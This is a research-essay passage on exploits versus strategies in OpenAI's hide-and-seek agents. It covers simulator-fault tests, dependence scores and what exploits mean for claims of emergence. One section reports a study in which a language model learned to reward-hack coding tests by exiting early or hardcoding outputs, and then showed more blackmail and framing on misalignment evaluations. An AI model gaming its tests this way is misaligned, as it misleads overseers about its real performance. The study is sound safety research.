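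**Seeker trapping.** The hiders in the food protection game never collect the food, but they keep the seekers away from it. Each of the 50 pellets is worth 3 points to every seeker, so a perfect trap can deny each seeker up to 150 points. The large fort that the researchers had expected would have denied the seekers the same resource. Trapping would count as an exploit only if the researchers had meant frozen players to be left alone, and they give no sign of that.

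**The StarCraft II hand-over.** The agents hand their units over to the game's built-in AI, which is close to the opposite of acquiring a resource. They decide only that the AI should take over, and they cannot direct it. One could argue that they have acquired the services of a competent fighter, but the hand-over may help them win without adding to what they control.

In this case, the agents exploited an error without seeking power. They raised their reward by giving up control of everything they had. The incentive to gain power that Carlsmith describes holds other things being equal, and here they were not, because the built-in AI fought well and learning to fight was hard.

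### Surfing with permission

If hide-and-seek came with a manual, written before training, that allowed players to ride a box while standing on it, the code and the trained policy would be the same.

If the designers had intended to allow box surfing, the seeker would still be taking control of a useful box, so surfing would still be resource acquisition. It would not be an exploit, because the implemented dynamics would match the intended ones. Whether surfing is an exploit therefore depends on the game the designers meant to build as well as on the movement itself.

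The manual's permission means that the seekers did not break the rules by surfing, but it does not make surfing realistic or help anyone judge whether the skill would transfer to a robot.

It also matters when the designers permitted riding. If they had clearly ruled it out and changed the manual only after seeing it, they would have changed the game for later players, but the first surfers would still have relied on something the designers did not believe they had built. Otherwise, designers could make any past exploit stop counting as one by editing the manual. If the original manual did not cover riding, a new sentence permitting it fills a gap instead of reversing a rule.

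Permission to use an exploit can make a large difference, but only to an agent that can read it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a language model on 103 coding problems after deliberately making the tests incorrect. The model could pass by exiting the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. In some runs, the prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

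The model learned to cheat whether or not it had this permission. The researchers then tested its behaviour in unrelated situations, for example whether it would use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Learning to cheat without permission made the model more misaligned on these tests, but when it had permission, its scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

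The same exploit thus supported different conclusions about the model, depending on what the prompt had allowed. This is good evidence that observers need to know what the designers intended. It also shows that designers' intentions can affect the learning itself in language models, which the reply about invisible intention rules out for the agents of 2019.

The effect is not fully reliable. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from such permission in the models it tested. Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance, by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This model spoke approvingly of reward hacking when asked, but after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had received no permission. A model's stated approval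 of an exploit is therefore a poor guide to how learning the exploit will affect it.

### A player who knows about the bug

A person playing as a seeker might climb onto a box, find that it moves, realise that this must be a bug, and use it to win. Another player might find the same trick and think it is a feature of the game.

Both players gain control of a box by relying on the same error, so the two questions have the same answers for each of them and for a trained seeker. But only the first player is cheating. An observer could reasonably expect that player to look for other bugs, and perhaps to stop surfing when a referee is watching, while the second player would probably carry on. Cheating requires some understanding of how the game was meant to work as well as how it actually works, and there is no evidence that the 2019 agents had any understanding of what was intended.

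A player who knowingly exploits a bug is also a problem for the exclusivity argument. The player plans ahead, picks an object because of what it will make possible, and carries out the plan. This still seems to be a strategy, even though the player knows it relies on a bug.

The argument works only for a player whose goal is to win the game as its designers intended. Such a player gains nothing by surfing, just as a chess player who wants to win fairly gains nothing by moving a piece while the opponent is out of the room. Illegitimate moves don't help this player, so in this case the two labels do exclude each other. The reward function in hide-and-seek had no term for following the designers' unwritten rules, so training didn't give the agents that goal.

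Agents built on pretrained models might come closer to it. In *AgentGarten*, a hider moved a panel to block an entrance, and a seeker whose first leap from a ramp fell short moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. The paper reports no box surfing, but this does not show that the players respected the rules. They had far less practice than the 2019 agents, and the paper does not specify whether its version of the game lets a player move a box while standing on it.

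## Tests that could tell a strategy from an exploit

Researchers can help show whether a behaviour relies on an error in the simulation by correcting the suspected error and seeing how the agents' scores change. They can also make an object useless and see whether agents still take it, which helps show whether agents take it because it is useful. No experiment can establish what the designers intended, so someone must first judge which feature of the simulation is an error.

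### Correcting the fault and replaying the policy

The most direct test is to freeze the trained policy's parameters, correct the suspected simulator fault and have the policy play the same frozen opponents again. If its score collapses, its success depended on the fault.

In box surfing, the suspected fault is that the move action pushes an agent forward without pushing anything backward. One correction would apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on. Movement on the floor would be unaffected because the floor doesn't move, but when an agent stands on a box it is holding, the two forces would cancel and the ride would stop. A cruder correction that switched off the move force whenever an agent left the floor would also stop surfing, but agents could no longer drive themselves up ramps, so ordinary ramp use would look like an exploit too.

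*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited robotics benchmarks in which simulated robots put objects into containers. The physics engine PhysX sometimes reported an overlap of about 2 cm between an object and a thin container wall when the two weren't touching, and threw the object out at several metres per second. The researchers' tool replays a recorded episode exactly, then reruns it with one setting changed, starting 0.1 seconds before the event. In this case, they limited how fast the engine could push the object out.

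On five tasks, a robot-control model called LingBot-VA had 59 episodes with this fault. With the limit on, 21 of its 40 failures became successes and 10 of its 19 successes became failures. The fault can produce a success because a can thrown into the air sometimes lands back in the basket. The same limit changed no outcome in 133 episodes without the fault. These were accidents, not learned exploits, but the procedure would work for either.

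When Zhou and colleagues kept the limit on throughout new episodes, success on one basket task fell from 90 to 50 per cent, although only 2 of the 20 original episodes contained the fault. Repairing the collision-detection threshold that caused the false contacts instead let LingBot-VA succeed in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, compared with 89 before, and barely changed its results on 39 other tasks.

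Replaying recorded actions is less useful when agents compete, because recorded opponents can't react to the correction. In hide-and-seek, if a corrected wall keeps a ramp inside the arena, seekers that can respond might fetch it, but recorded seekers would act as if it were gone. The frozen policies therefore have to choose their actions again in the corrected simulator.

### A dependence score

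A simple number can express how much a policy relies on a fault. Let A be the policy's average return minus that of a baseline policy in the original game, and let A′ be the same difference in the corrected game. If A is positive, the *dependence score* is the share of the advantage that the correction removes:

D = (A − A′) / A

A suitable baseline for box surfing is a seeker policy saved just before surfing appeared, and for ramp use, one saved just before seekers learned to climb. The opponents should be hiders from the same point in training, because hiders that lock every box would leave seekers no box to surf on.

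The returns in this table are invented. They are averages per seeker over the 144 scoring steps, so they must lie between −144 and +144.

| | Box surfing | Ramp use |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, original game | +20 | +40 |
| Baseline, original game | −100 | −120 |
| Advantage A | 120 | 160 |
| Policy, corrected game | −94 | +32 |
| Baseline, corrected game | −100 | −120 |
| Advantage A′ | 6 | 152 |
| Dependence score D | 0.95 | 0.05 |

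In this example, surfing loses 95 per cent of its advantage and ramp use loses 5 per cent. Ramp use would plausibly lose a little, because an agent climbing an unlocked ramp would now push it backward slightly.

Subtracting the baseline prevents a general change in difficulty from looking like dependence on the fault. If the correction made all seekers slower and both policies lost 20 points, the advantage and the score would stay the same. A score above 1 means that the policy does worse than the baseline once the fault is gone, and a negative score means that the fault was reducing the policy's advantage. The score is unreliable when A is small. If A is 4 points, a chance error of 2 points in A′ changes D by 0.5.

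Even a score of 0.95 would show only that surfing depends on the corrected force, not that the force was an error.

### Why retraining gives a different answer

Retraining starts again from random parameters in the corrected game, so it tests which strategies that game rewards and training can find. Replay tests what one policy relies on, so the two tests can give different results.

| Replay in the corrected game | Retraining in the corrected game | Likely explanation |
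|---|---|---|
| Advantage survives | Same behaviour returns | The behaviour does not need the fault |
| Advantage disappears | Same behaviour returns | A real skill was tuned to the old physics |
| Advantage disappears | Another behaviour serves the same end | The fault supplied one means to a lasting end |
| Advantage disappears | Nothing similar appears | The fault may have made the object useful |

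Ramp removal would probably fit the third row, with retrained hiders locking the ramps instead. Box surfing might fit the fourth.

*Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) already describes training agents from scratch after changing their speed, their awareness of being visible or the complexity of the environment, to see which features produced which strategies.

Baker and colleagues did something similar when they reduced the variety of their arenas. They held the batch size constant and counted the stages that appeared:

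| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shape | Starting places | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Agents reached all six stages with random walls, even when the researchers fixed the team size and the number and shape of the boxes. Without walls, they reached four at most. Removing the walls reduces variety, gives hiders room to run and leaves fewer places to block off, so the table doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

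Surfing appeared in only three of these seven settings, although the researchers do not report changing the move force in any of them. A strategy can therefore fail to appear even when the physics allows it. Anyone who corrects the force that makes surfing possible, retrains and sees no surfing needs comparison runs with the original force to tell whether the correction was responsible.

In the simpler *quadrant arena*, agents could not lock the ramp, and hiders pulled it indoors instead. In one recorded game, a hider fetched the ramp while its teammate dragged a box out of a corner and passed it over. Hiders thus still pursued the goal of keeping the ramp from seekers when one way to do it was unavailable. The arena also differed from the main one in its layout and number of objects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing locking.

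*AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) repeated the experiment in a quadrant arena with sides of 9 metres instead of 6. With random starting positions, seekers learned to use the ramp in 60 per cent of training runs, and hiders learned to defend against it, again by dragging it indoors, in 25 per cent. Both figures rose to 100 per cent when a second learning system chose where the boxes and the ramp started and was rewarded for setups in which the agents predicted their own returns badly.

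A few retraining runs can give a misleading result. If a strategy appears in a quarter of runs, the chance that it appears in none of three runs is 42 per cent (0.75³). It takes 11 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

### Varying friction, time step and contact settings

If researchers suspect the physics engine but don't know what is wrong with it, they can vary its settings one at a time, run the frozen policy at each value, and record how often the behaviour succeeds. As the simulation becomes more accurate, the success rate should settle towards a stable value if the behaviour relies on a real physical effect, but change sharply or drop to zero if it relies on the engine's approximations.

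Zhou and colleagues tested a simulated can at 300 positions inside a basket. Under the benchmark's settings, PhysX threw the can out from 91 per cent of them. Making the can ten times heavier or increasing the number of solver iterations left the figure at 90 per cent. Limiting the speed at which overlapping bodies separate to 0.1 metres per second reduced it to zero. In MuJoCo, the figure was 5 per cent with the default contact setting and 42 per cent when contacts corrected overlaps more quickly. This pattern suggests that the can was thrown out because of how the engines resolve overlaps, not because of the can itself.

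The same method could show how ramp launching works. The height seekers reach should change much more with contact stiffness and time step if the engine is pushing overlapping bodies apart than if the seekers are running off the top of the ramp. For ramp removal, researchers could check whether the ramp still passes through the wall with shorter time steps and stiffer contacts.

Box surfing would probably pass such a test, because the engine computes it correctly. In the earlier example of a 50 kg rider on a 30 kg box, with a push of 400 newtons, raising the coefficient of friction from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the acceleration from 2 to 1 m/s², and at 0.5 the box does not move. But higher friction also slows and eventually stops an agent dragging the box from beside it, so sensitivity to friction doesn't separate the exploit from the ordinary skill.

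Other methods check the simulator directly. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) tests whether simulated motion obeys equations that correct physics must satisfy, such as the one stating that a rigid link's length stays fixed. In data without measurement noise, the method identified the violated equation for all 15 planted faults. A simulator can pass this check and still have incorrect physics.

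A momentum check would flag box surfing, but it would also flag ordinary running, because hide-and-seek agents never push against the floor. Such a check finds departures from real physics, including some that the designers had accepted. Automatic detectors also raise many false alarms. On two of the robot benchmarks, people checked events that Zhou and colleagues' tool had flagged and found that fewer than a third were real.

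### Moving the policy to another physics engine

Researchers can also run the frozen policy in a different physics engine. An exploit of one engine's contact calculations is unlikely to work in an engine that handles contact differently, but a robust skill should still work.

Failure in the new engine is weak evidence of an exploit, because a real skill can also fail when the physics changes. *PolySim* (2025) reports on a simulated humanoid that had to follow a set movement. A policy trained in the simulator Isaac Gym succeeded every time in Genesis, another simulator, but only 10 per cent of the time in MuJoCo. Training in both Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim gave the same two results. Adding Genesis to the training raised success in MuJoCo to 100 per cent. The earlier policies may have been tuned too closely to the engines they were trained in, and a tester who had tried only Genesis would have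 seen no problem.

Varying the physics during training can have a similar effect. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) describes an excavator policy that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in a second simulator and on a real machine. A version trained without the main variations succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time.

Real objects can produce the same kind of false positive. In *PGDG* (2026), a robot handled a cardboard object that the simulator had treated as rigid. The real cardboard gave way at the edges and slipped, so some otherwise sound sequences of contacts failed. A tester who counted every such failure as an exploit would misclassify a legitimate skill.

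The value of such a test also depends on how much of the behaviour the new engine has to reproduce. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) describes moving a policy for grasping mugs from PhysX to Newton. The policy controlled the approach and decided when to close the gripper, but a standard procedure performed the lift after contact on both sides of the handle. The transfer is a reasonable test of how the policy approaches the mug, but it cannot reveal an exploit in the lift.

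Success in a second engine can also mislead, because both engines may have the same fault. Two simulators can even run on the same engine. The robot benchmarks RoboTwin and RoboDojo use different simulation software, but both rely on PhysX, and Zhou and colleagues found objects flying out of place in both. Genesis handles contact much as MuJoCo does, so a ramp that squeezes through a soft wall in one might do so in the other.

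The shared fault behind box surfing would be in the game's own code. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt hide-and-seek in a simulation system called Madrona. According to the Madrona website, this version uses the system's own basic physics library instead of MuJoCo. In a simplified diagram of the code, the move action applies a force to the agent without checking what the agent is standing on. If the full code works the same way, and an agent can grab the box beneath it, surfing could still occur with the new physics engine.

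### Exploits of learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Researchers can train a policy inside one instead of in a hand-written simulator, and any wrong prediction is then a possible dynamics error.

Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 Doom agent, which stopped simulated monsters from shooting fireballs, is an early example. In a passage that Dharna and colleagues quote, Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the agent's controller received the hidden states of the network that predicted the game, like a player with access to the game engine's memory, and found movements that manipulated those states. Replaying the policy in the real game is an unusually good test here, because the real game is what the network was meant to imitate.

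More accurate predictions do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies inside learned models of a four-legged robot and tested them in a MuJoCo simulation. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of a published model that had produced working policies. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. These failures may not all be exploits, but prediction error was clearly a poor guide to whether a policy would work.

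*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a reason why policies can exploit learned simulators. Developers usually train a simulator to reduce its average error one step ahead, but a policy trained in it is rewarded for exploiting any error that raises its score. The simulator can be accurate almost everywhere and still be wrong in the few situations that the policy learns to reach.

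*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two sets of transition dynamics *exploitable* if some policy π scores higher than another policy π′ under one set and lower under the other. This corresponds to a dependence score above 1, where correcting the fault reverses the ranking of policy and baseline. The invented surfing policy loses 95 per cent of its advantage but stays 6 points ahead of its baseline, so the pair does not meet the definition. The dependence score can therefore show heavy reliance on a fault even when the ranking stays the same.

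The paper proves that, in a world with finitely many states and actions, almost any imperfect model has some reversal if the set of possible policies is rich enough. The exceptions are models under which all policies score the same and models that rank every policy correctly. The theorem does not show that training will find a reversal or that the reversal will be large.

It also gives a condition under which large reversals cannot occur. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no two policies can swap places by more than ε points in both worlds if

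1 / (1 − γ) < √(ε / δ)

Here γ is the discount factor and δ is the greatest difference between the two worlds' probabilities for what happens next. With hide-and-seek's discount factor of 0.998, the left side is 500, which is also the highest possible return. To rule out reversals of more than a tenth of that, or 50 points, δ must be below 50/500² = 0.0002. Hide-and-seek has several learning agents and continuous positions, so this calculation only illustrates how accurate a model must be before accuracy alone guarantees safety over a long horizon.

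*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) offers a measure for planners that improve a plan step by step inside a world model. It counts the problems that an earlier version of the plan would have solved but the final version fails. Researchers could run a similar test on hide-and-seek by saving policies throughout training and running them all in the corrected game. If returns there fall while returns in the original game keep rising, the policies have probably begun to exploit the fault.

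### Making the object useless

The tests so far check whether a behaviour depends on a simulator error. To test whether hiders lock ramps because seekers can use them, researchers could keep the physics unchanged and make the ramps too low to get anyone over a wall, but still movable and lockable. If retrained hiders left these ramps alone, this would be good evidence that locking served to deny seekers a resource. If hiders kept locking them, the ramps would have to be useful in some other way, for example as obstacles.

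Replaying the frozen hiders in this arena would test whether they adapt without new training. They might well keep locking the ramps, but this would not show that they value locking for its own sake. Agents observe the sizes of boxes but not of ramps, so they might not be able to tell that anything had changed. They could more easily notice that the seekers were missing, but the policy never played without seekers in training, so odd behaviour could also be due to confusion.

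Baker and colleagues tested frozen policies with up to six hiders or four ramps, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually. This result does not show that hiders would respond if an object stopped being useful.

Their transfer tests are more informative about flexibility. They took agents trained in hide-and-seek, reset the last layer of the networks and trained them further on five new single-agent tasks. For comparison, they used agents trained from scratch and agents previously rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks:

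- *Lock and Return*: find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point.
- *Sequential Lock*: lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover, using ramps to move between rooms.
- *Construction from Blueprint*: put boxes on marked sites.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the exploring agents at counting boxes that had disappeared behind walls. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they eventually did as well as agents trained from scratch but learned more slowly. This is surprising, since hiders had built shelters over millions of games.

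The researchers also compared policies saved at each of the six stages. On Lock and Return, the final policy did 20 per cent better than the first, which suggests that memory and navigation had improved. On the two construction tasks, a policy from the first stage, before agents had used any tools, did about as well as later ones.

OpenAI concluded that the agents could move objects precisely in the game but could not use this skill elsewhere without a lot more training. So there is good evidence that training produces different methods in different arenas, but much less evidence that a single trained policy can use its skill with objects for a new purpose. The transfer tasks used the same actions and types of object as hide-and-seek, so they could not show whether any skill depended on a simulator fault.

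### The missing experiment on box surfing

Baker and colleagues do not report removing the surfing mechanism and retraining the agents, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for large-scale training, lists four stages in the same environment, ending with ramp locking. Kanitscheider and Edwards's results also end at ramp defence. Neither study was designed to test surfing, so its absence from their results is weak evidence of what would happen without the mechanism.

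Simulation speed is no longer a serious obstacle. Surfing appeared after 380 million episodes of 240 steps each, or about 91 billion steps. Shacklett and colleagues report more than 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 91 billion steps would take about 13 hours, not counting the time to train the networks.

A good experiment would train one group of agents with the original move force and another with a force that also pushes back on whatever the agent stands on. The comparison would be useful only if the first group learned surfing in most runs. In the second group, surfing should disappear, and hiders should have much less reason to lock spare boxes. If they still locked them as often, surf defence would need another explanation. Instead of surfing, seekers might learn to use the boxes only as places to look over the shelter wall.

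## What the exploits do to claims of emergence

Nobody has published a version of hide-and-seek without the mechanism behind box surfing, so it isn't known how far the game would have developed without it. But one can still check how much the published claims depend on surfing. The main claim is that complex strategies *emerged* from simple rules and competition.

Researchers use the word "emergence" in several ways. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes it as higher-level patterns that arise from interactions among simpler parts that lack those patterns. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) concentrates on groups that behave like a single agent, such as a termite colony building a mound. It treats the tool use in hide-and-seek separately, as emergent behaviour of individual agents. Neither definition depends on whether a behaviour relies on a fault in the simulation.

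For hide-and-seek, it helps to separate four claims that people make with the word:

- *Unrewarded behaviour*: the reward function has no term for what the agents learned to do.
- *Surprise*: the designers did not expect it.
- *Continuing novelty*: competition kept producing new strategies.
- *Outside relevance*: the skills matter beyond the game.

The table shows how counting or excluding box surfing affects each claim. Excluding it also removes surf defence from the sequence, because hiders would have had no surfers to defend against.

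| Claim | Surfing counted | Surfing excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded behaviour | True of all six strategies | True of the remaining four |
| Surprise | True of the last two strategies | No surprising stage remains in the main game |
| Continuing novelty | Five successive responses | Three, ending where the designers expected |
| Outside relevance | One skill would fail under real physics | The remaining skills resemble things people do |

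### Unrewarded behaviour and supplied tools

The first claim still holds, because the reward function has no term for riding a box or building a fort, but it is a weak claim. A chess program rewarded only for winning still learns to protect its king. In hide-and-seek, even running away is unrewarded in this sense, because hiders are rewarded only for being out of sight.

A behaviour can also be unrewarded and still owe a lot to the designers, who supplied the objects and actions that each strategy needed.

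| Strategy | What the designers supplied | What training had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Fort building | Boxes, locks that opponents cannot undo, a preparation phase | Closing off a space before the seekers move |
| Ramp use | Movable ramps, and walls that a ramp can get an agent over | Taking a ramp to the shelter and jumping in |
| Ramp defence | Ramps that agents can lock | Locking them far away before building |
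| Box surfing | A move force that works off the ground, and a grab that works on the box below | Boarding a box from a locked ramp and riding it |
| Surf defence | The same locks | Locking boxes that the fort does not need |

Baker and colleagues report that agents could need drastically more training if each had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team, or if the minimum number of elongated boxes changed. The designers therefore contributed substantially, but they did not specify the order of the strategies or how agents combined the tools.

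The designers also supplied the elements that make surfing possible, but they didn't know what those elements could do together. Surfing was therefore the least planned of the six strategies. If "emergent" means "not put there on purpose", it is the best example in the experiment, even though it is the skill least suited to a physical world.

The researchers also decided which unplanned behaviours could stay. According to Dharna and colleagues, the sequence of forts, ramps and later strategies appeared after the researchers had stopped hiders from running away endlessly. Box surfing remained in the published game. The researchers may have treated the two differently because endless running left the seekers with no good response and so ended the contest, while surfing led to another round. But researchers who fix the exploits that stop a sequence and keep those that extend it will tend to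 get a long one, so the number of strategies partly reflects their choices.

### Where the surprise came from

Quanta Magazine reports that the OpenAI team had predicted hiding, chasing and forts, and that none of the first four strategies surprised the team. The first surprise was surfing, which was also the first strategy to rely on a mechanism the designers had not planned.

This is probably because designers can work out many of the uses of objects they chose themselves, but can't make predictions from a mechanism they don't know about. Anyone who puts ramps in an arena with walls, for example, can guess that a seeker might use a ramp to climb over a wall. In a game with few kinds of object, many of the surprises will therefore come from what the designers misunderstand about the game.

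Some researchers make surprise part of the definition of emergence. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, propose a test with three conditions:

- *Design*: someone builds a system by describing local interactions between its parts.
- *Observation*: an observer who is fully aware of the design describes the system's overall behaviour in different terms.
- *Surprise*: the link between the local interactions and the overall behaviour is not obvious to that observer.

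One of their examples is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right, and when it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. A person can know both rules and still not predict that, over tens of thousands of moves, the ant will begin to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction.

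The surprise at box surfing may have had a different source. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies, which suggests that the observers were not fully aware of the design. They had written the code for the move action but seem to have misunderstood, or only partly understood, what it allowed. Surfing is fairly easy to predict once someone explains the mechanism, but no similar correction makes the ant's highway obvious.

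Ronald and colleagues judge emergence by how quickly the surprise fades. They don't count a robot's wall following as emergent, because an observer who knows its two component behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls, can readily deduce the result. By this standard, box surfing is a doubtful case. Surf defence is even more doubtful, since hiders had already learned to lock up ramps that seekers could use.

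Surfing arguably looks easy only in hindsight. The designers had the code in front of them and missed the exploit, and the agents still had to discover a long sequence of actions. This is a fair defence of the agents' achievement, but it also shows how much the test depends on the observer. Ronald and colleagues accept this, noting that simulated flocking was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but that one could now deny it the label because the technique has become common in computer graphics.

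Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, distinguish two kinds of surprise. They imagine an engineer who uses simulated evolution to produce a robot that clears litter from offices. The robot picks up 72 per cent of the items it finds, and the engineer cannot fully explain how. They call this "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer expected the method to produce something that worked. "Surprising surprise" leaves the observer completely taken aback. The first four stages of hide-and-seek are at most unsurprising surprises, while box surfing comes closer to a surprising one.

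Self-play can produce surprising strategies without an exploit, but the best evidence for this comes from outside the six-stage sequence. Nobody reported a fault behind the trap in the food protection game or AlphaGo's Move 37.

### Six strategies or four

Five strategies, including surfing and surf defence, followed running and chasing, each in response to an earlier one. Without those two, there would be only three, and about three-quarters of the training that led up to surf defence would have produced no new strategy.

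A possible compromise is to remove only surfing and credit the hiders with surf defence, for a total of five. After all, surf defence is not itself an exploit. Whether it still counts as an achievement depends on what one wants to credit:

- *Adaptation*: the hiders met a new threat and learned an effective answer to it. They had no way of knowing that the threat came from an oversight, and their response is just as good evidence of adaptation as ramp defence.
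- *A new strategy in the intended game*: if boxes could not carry riders, hiders would have had little reason to lock the spare ones. Surf defence does not show that the intended game contained another round of competition.

Suppose a shop's till has a fault that lets customers claim the same refund twice. The staff start marking every receipt, and the fraud stops. Marking receipts is competent and does not itself rely on a fault, but it would be odd to cite it as an innovation that normal trade produced.

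It is therefore fair to count five strategies when listing what the agents learned by legitimate means. But if each strategy is supposed to create the pressure for the next, those five don't explain why the hiders began to lock spare boxes. There were six strategies in the game as implemented, and four is the safest count of what the experiment showed about the intended game.

Baker and colleagues write that as many as six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy suggest that self-play in sufficiently complex environments could lead to "open-ended growth in complexity". They also acknowledge that the strategy space of hide-and-seek is "inherently bounded" and will probably not go beyond the six modes they found. Their claim about open-ended growth is therefore a projection to richer environments.

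The designers wrongly expected ramp defence to be the last strategy to emerge. If surfing is excluded, however, their forecast looks much better. Competition produced the strategies they thought their game contained and then, as far as anyone knows, no others. This is not certain, because a corrected game might have yielded something else in the same training time.

Supporters of the larger conclusion can still point to surfing. After a long period of training with no new strategy, the competing agents found an exploit that nobody knew about. This is good evidence that the pressure to improve persists after progress seems to have ended. But the exploit existed because the environment allowed more than its designers intended.

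Go is better evidence that a long sequence of strategies can develop without faulty rules. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned through self-play, rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years. It then discarded some of them for its own variations, which professional players now study. Go's short rules allow an enormous number of distinct strategies. Excluding surfing therefore makes hide-and-seek weaker evidence for autocurricula but does little to undermine the general idea.

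### Whether the skills matter outside the game

Baker and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept that competition can lead to "physically grounded and human-relevant behavior". Surfing is a poor example because it would not work under real physics. The other strategies all resemble things people do, such as barricading doors, climbing over walls and putting ladders where intruders cannot reach them.

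Quanta reported that the researchers saw the unexpected behaviours as proof that their system could discover tasks beyond what they had expected, in a setting with real-world rules. These two points conflict in the case of surfing, because the seekers could exceed the researchers' expectations only where one of the rules differed from the real world's.

Bowen Baker told Quanta that the team had not expected box surfing to happen, but that "it was exciting when it did." The excitement is understandable because the researchers wanted to see what agents would invent, but it does not show whether the invention would be useful elsewhere.

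Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI company Nnaisense, was more doubtful. He asked whether the result should surprise anyone after the success of learning agents in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and said, "I see no groundbreaking methods here." His doubt concerns the novelty of the research more than the behaviour of the agents. Baker and colleagues acknowledged using standard algorithms, but claimed to add a physical setting in which agents learn to use objects. Excluding surfing strengthens one part of Jaśkowski's case, since the remaining strategies did not surprise even the OpenAI team. But it also helps the claim about physical skills, because surfing is the stage that fits that claim least well.

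Igor Mordatch, one of the experiment's researchers, answered that hide-and-seek had given agents room to grow, and that they had taught themselves to make their own tools. That description fits the forts, which agents assembled from separate boxes, better than the ramps, which came ready-made. Mordatch also said the behaviour seemed humanlike, but that it was unclear whether the agents organised their knowledge as people do.

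Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart raised the more fundamental question of whether such work tries to mimic evolution's ability to fit agents to one niche, or the ability of people and other higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. Surfing looks like a clear case of fitting a niche, because it took hundreds of millions of games to learn and depends on a feature of one environment. But the question applies to the legitimate strategies too, so excluding surfing makes the remaining skills look more human without showing that they are more general. Agents also learned to climb ramps through a huge number of games in one kind of arena, and tests on other tasks found only modest benefits from this training.

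### Agents that already know about ramps

*AgentGarten*, published in October 2026, revisited hide-and-seek with agents built on GPT-6 Astra, a large pretrained model from OpenAI. One hider arranged the scene, then one seeker took over. Both received only first-person images, without coordinates, and acted by writing short Python programs. A neural network generated the images from the simulator's geometry.

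Each round consisted of five games, and each side recorded its lessons in a playbook that started empty. The hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4 (within 20 games), and the seekers used a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (within 50 games).

The paper's abstract contrasts learning in "just 4 rounds" with the millions needed by conventional reinforcement learning. But the main text says the figures are not a direct ratio of learning efficiency, because only the newer agents started with knowledge of objects and tools.

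Prior knowledge changes what "emergent" means for pretrained agents. When a network that starts with random parameters learns to climb a ramp, the behaviour must have come from its training in the game. When a pretrained agent does the same, it may be applying something its model learned from text or pictures. The model may even have learned about the 2019 experiment, which news outlets described in detail. Deciding whether a pretrained agent's behaviour is emergent therefore requires asking whether the model had already learned the idea, as well as whether anyone rewarded the behaviour.

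A dispute about a different experiment shows how researchers might investigate this. Flint Ashery and co-workers paired language-model agents from a larger population and asked each pair to choose the same name. Shared conventions spread through the population without central direction. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known outcome. To check, they showed a model the instructions and asked whether it recognised the set-up, what the best move was and how the game would end. The model identified a coordination game and predicted rapid agreement.

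In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that recognising the game would not tell an agent which name the population will adopt, because all the names are equally good. When they asked several models about the instructions, every reply assumed that there were only two players. An agent that kept the first name it agreed on with a partner would make it harder for the whole population to agree. Small groups of agents committed to another name could also overturn an established convention, which a memorised outcome would not explain.

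They concede that prior knowledge can spoil other experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Researchers have published a great deal about how people play it, and in informal tests, most models' answers cited this literature as the basis for their choices.

Hide-and-seek is closer to the ultimatum game in this respect. Shelters and ramps are obvious strategies to anyone who understands what walls do, and the 2019 paper describes both. Their appearance in *AgentGarten* is therefore weak evidence that the agents discovered a new idea, but better evidence that they could carry out a familiar one using only images. For example, the seeker whose first leap from a ramp fell short could not have learned the right distance from general knowledge about ramps.

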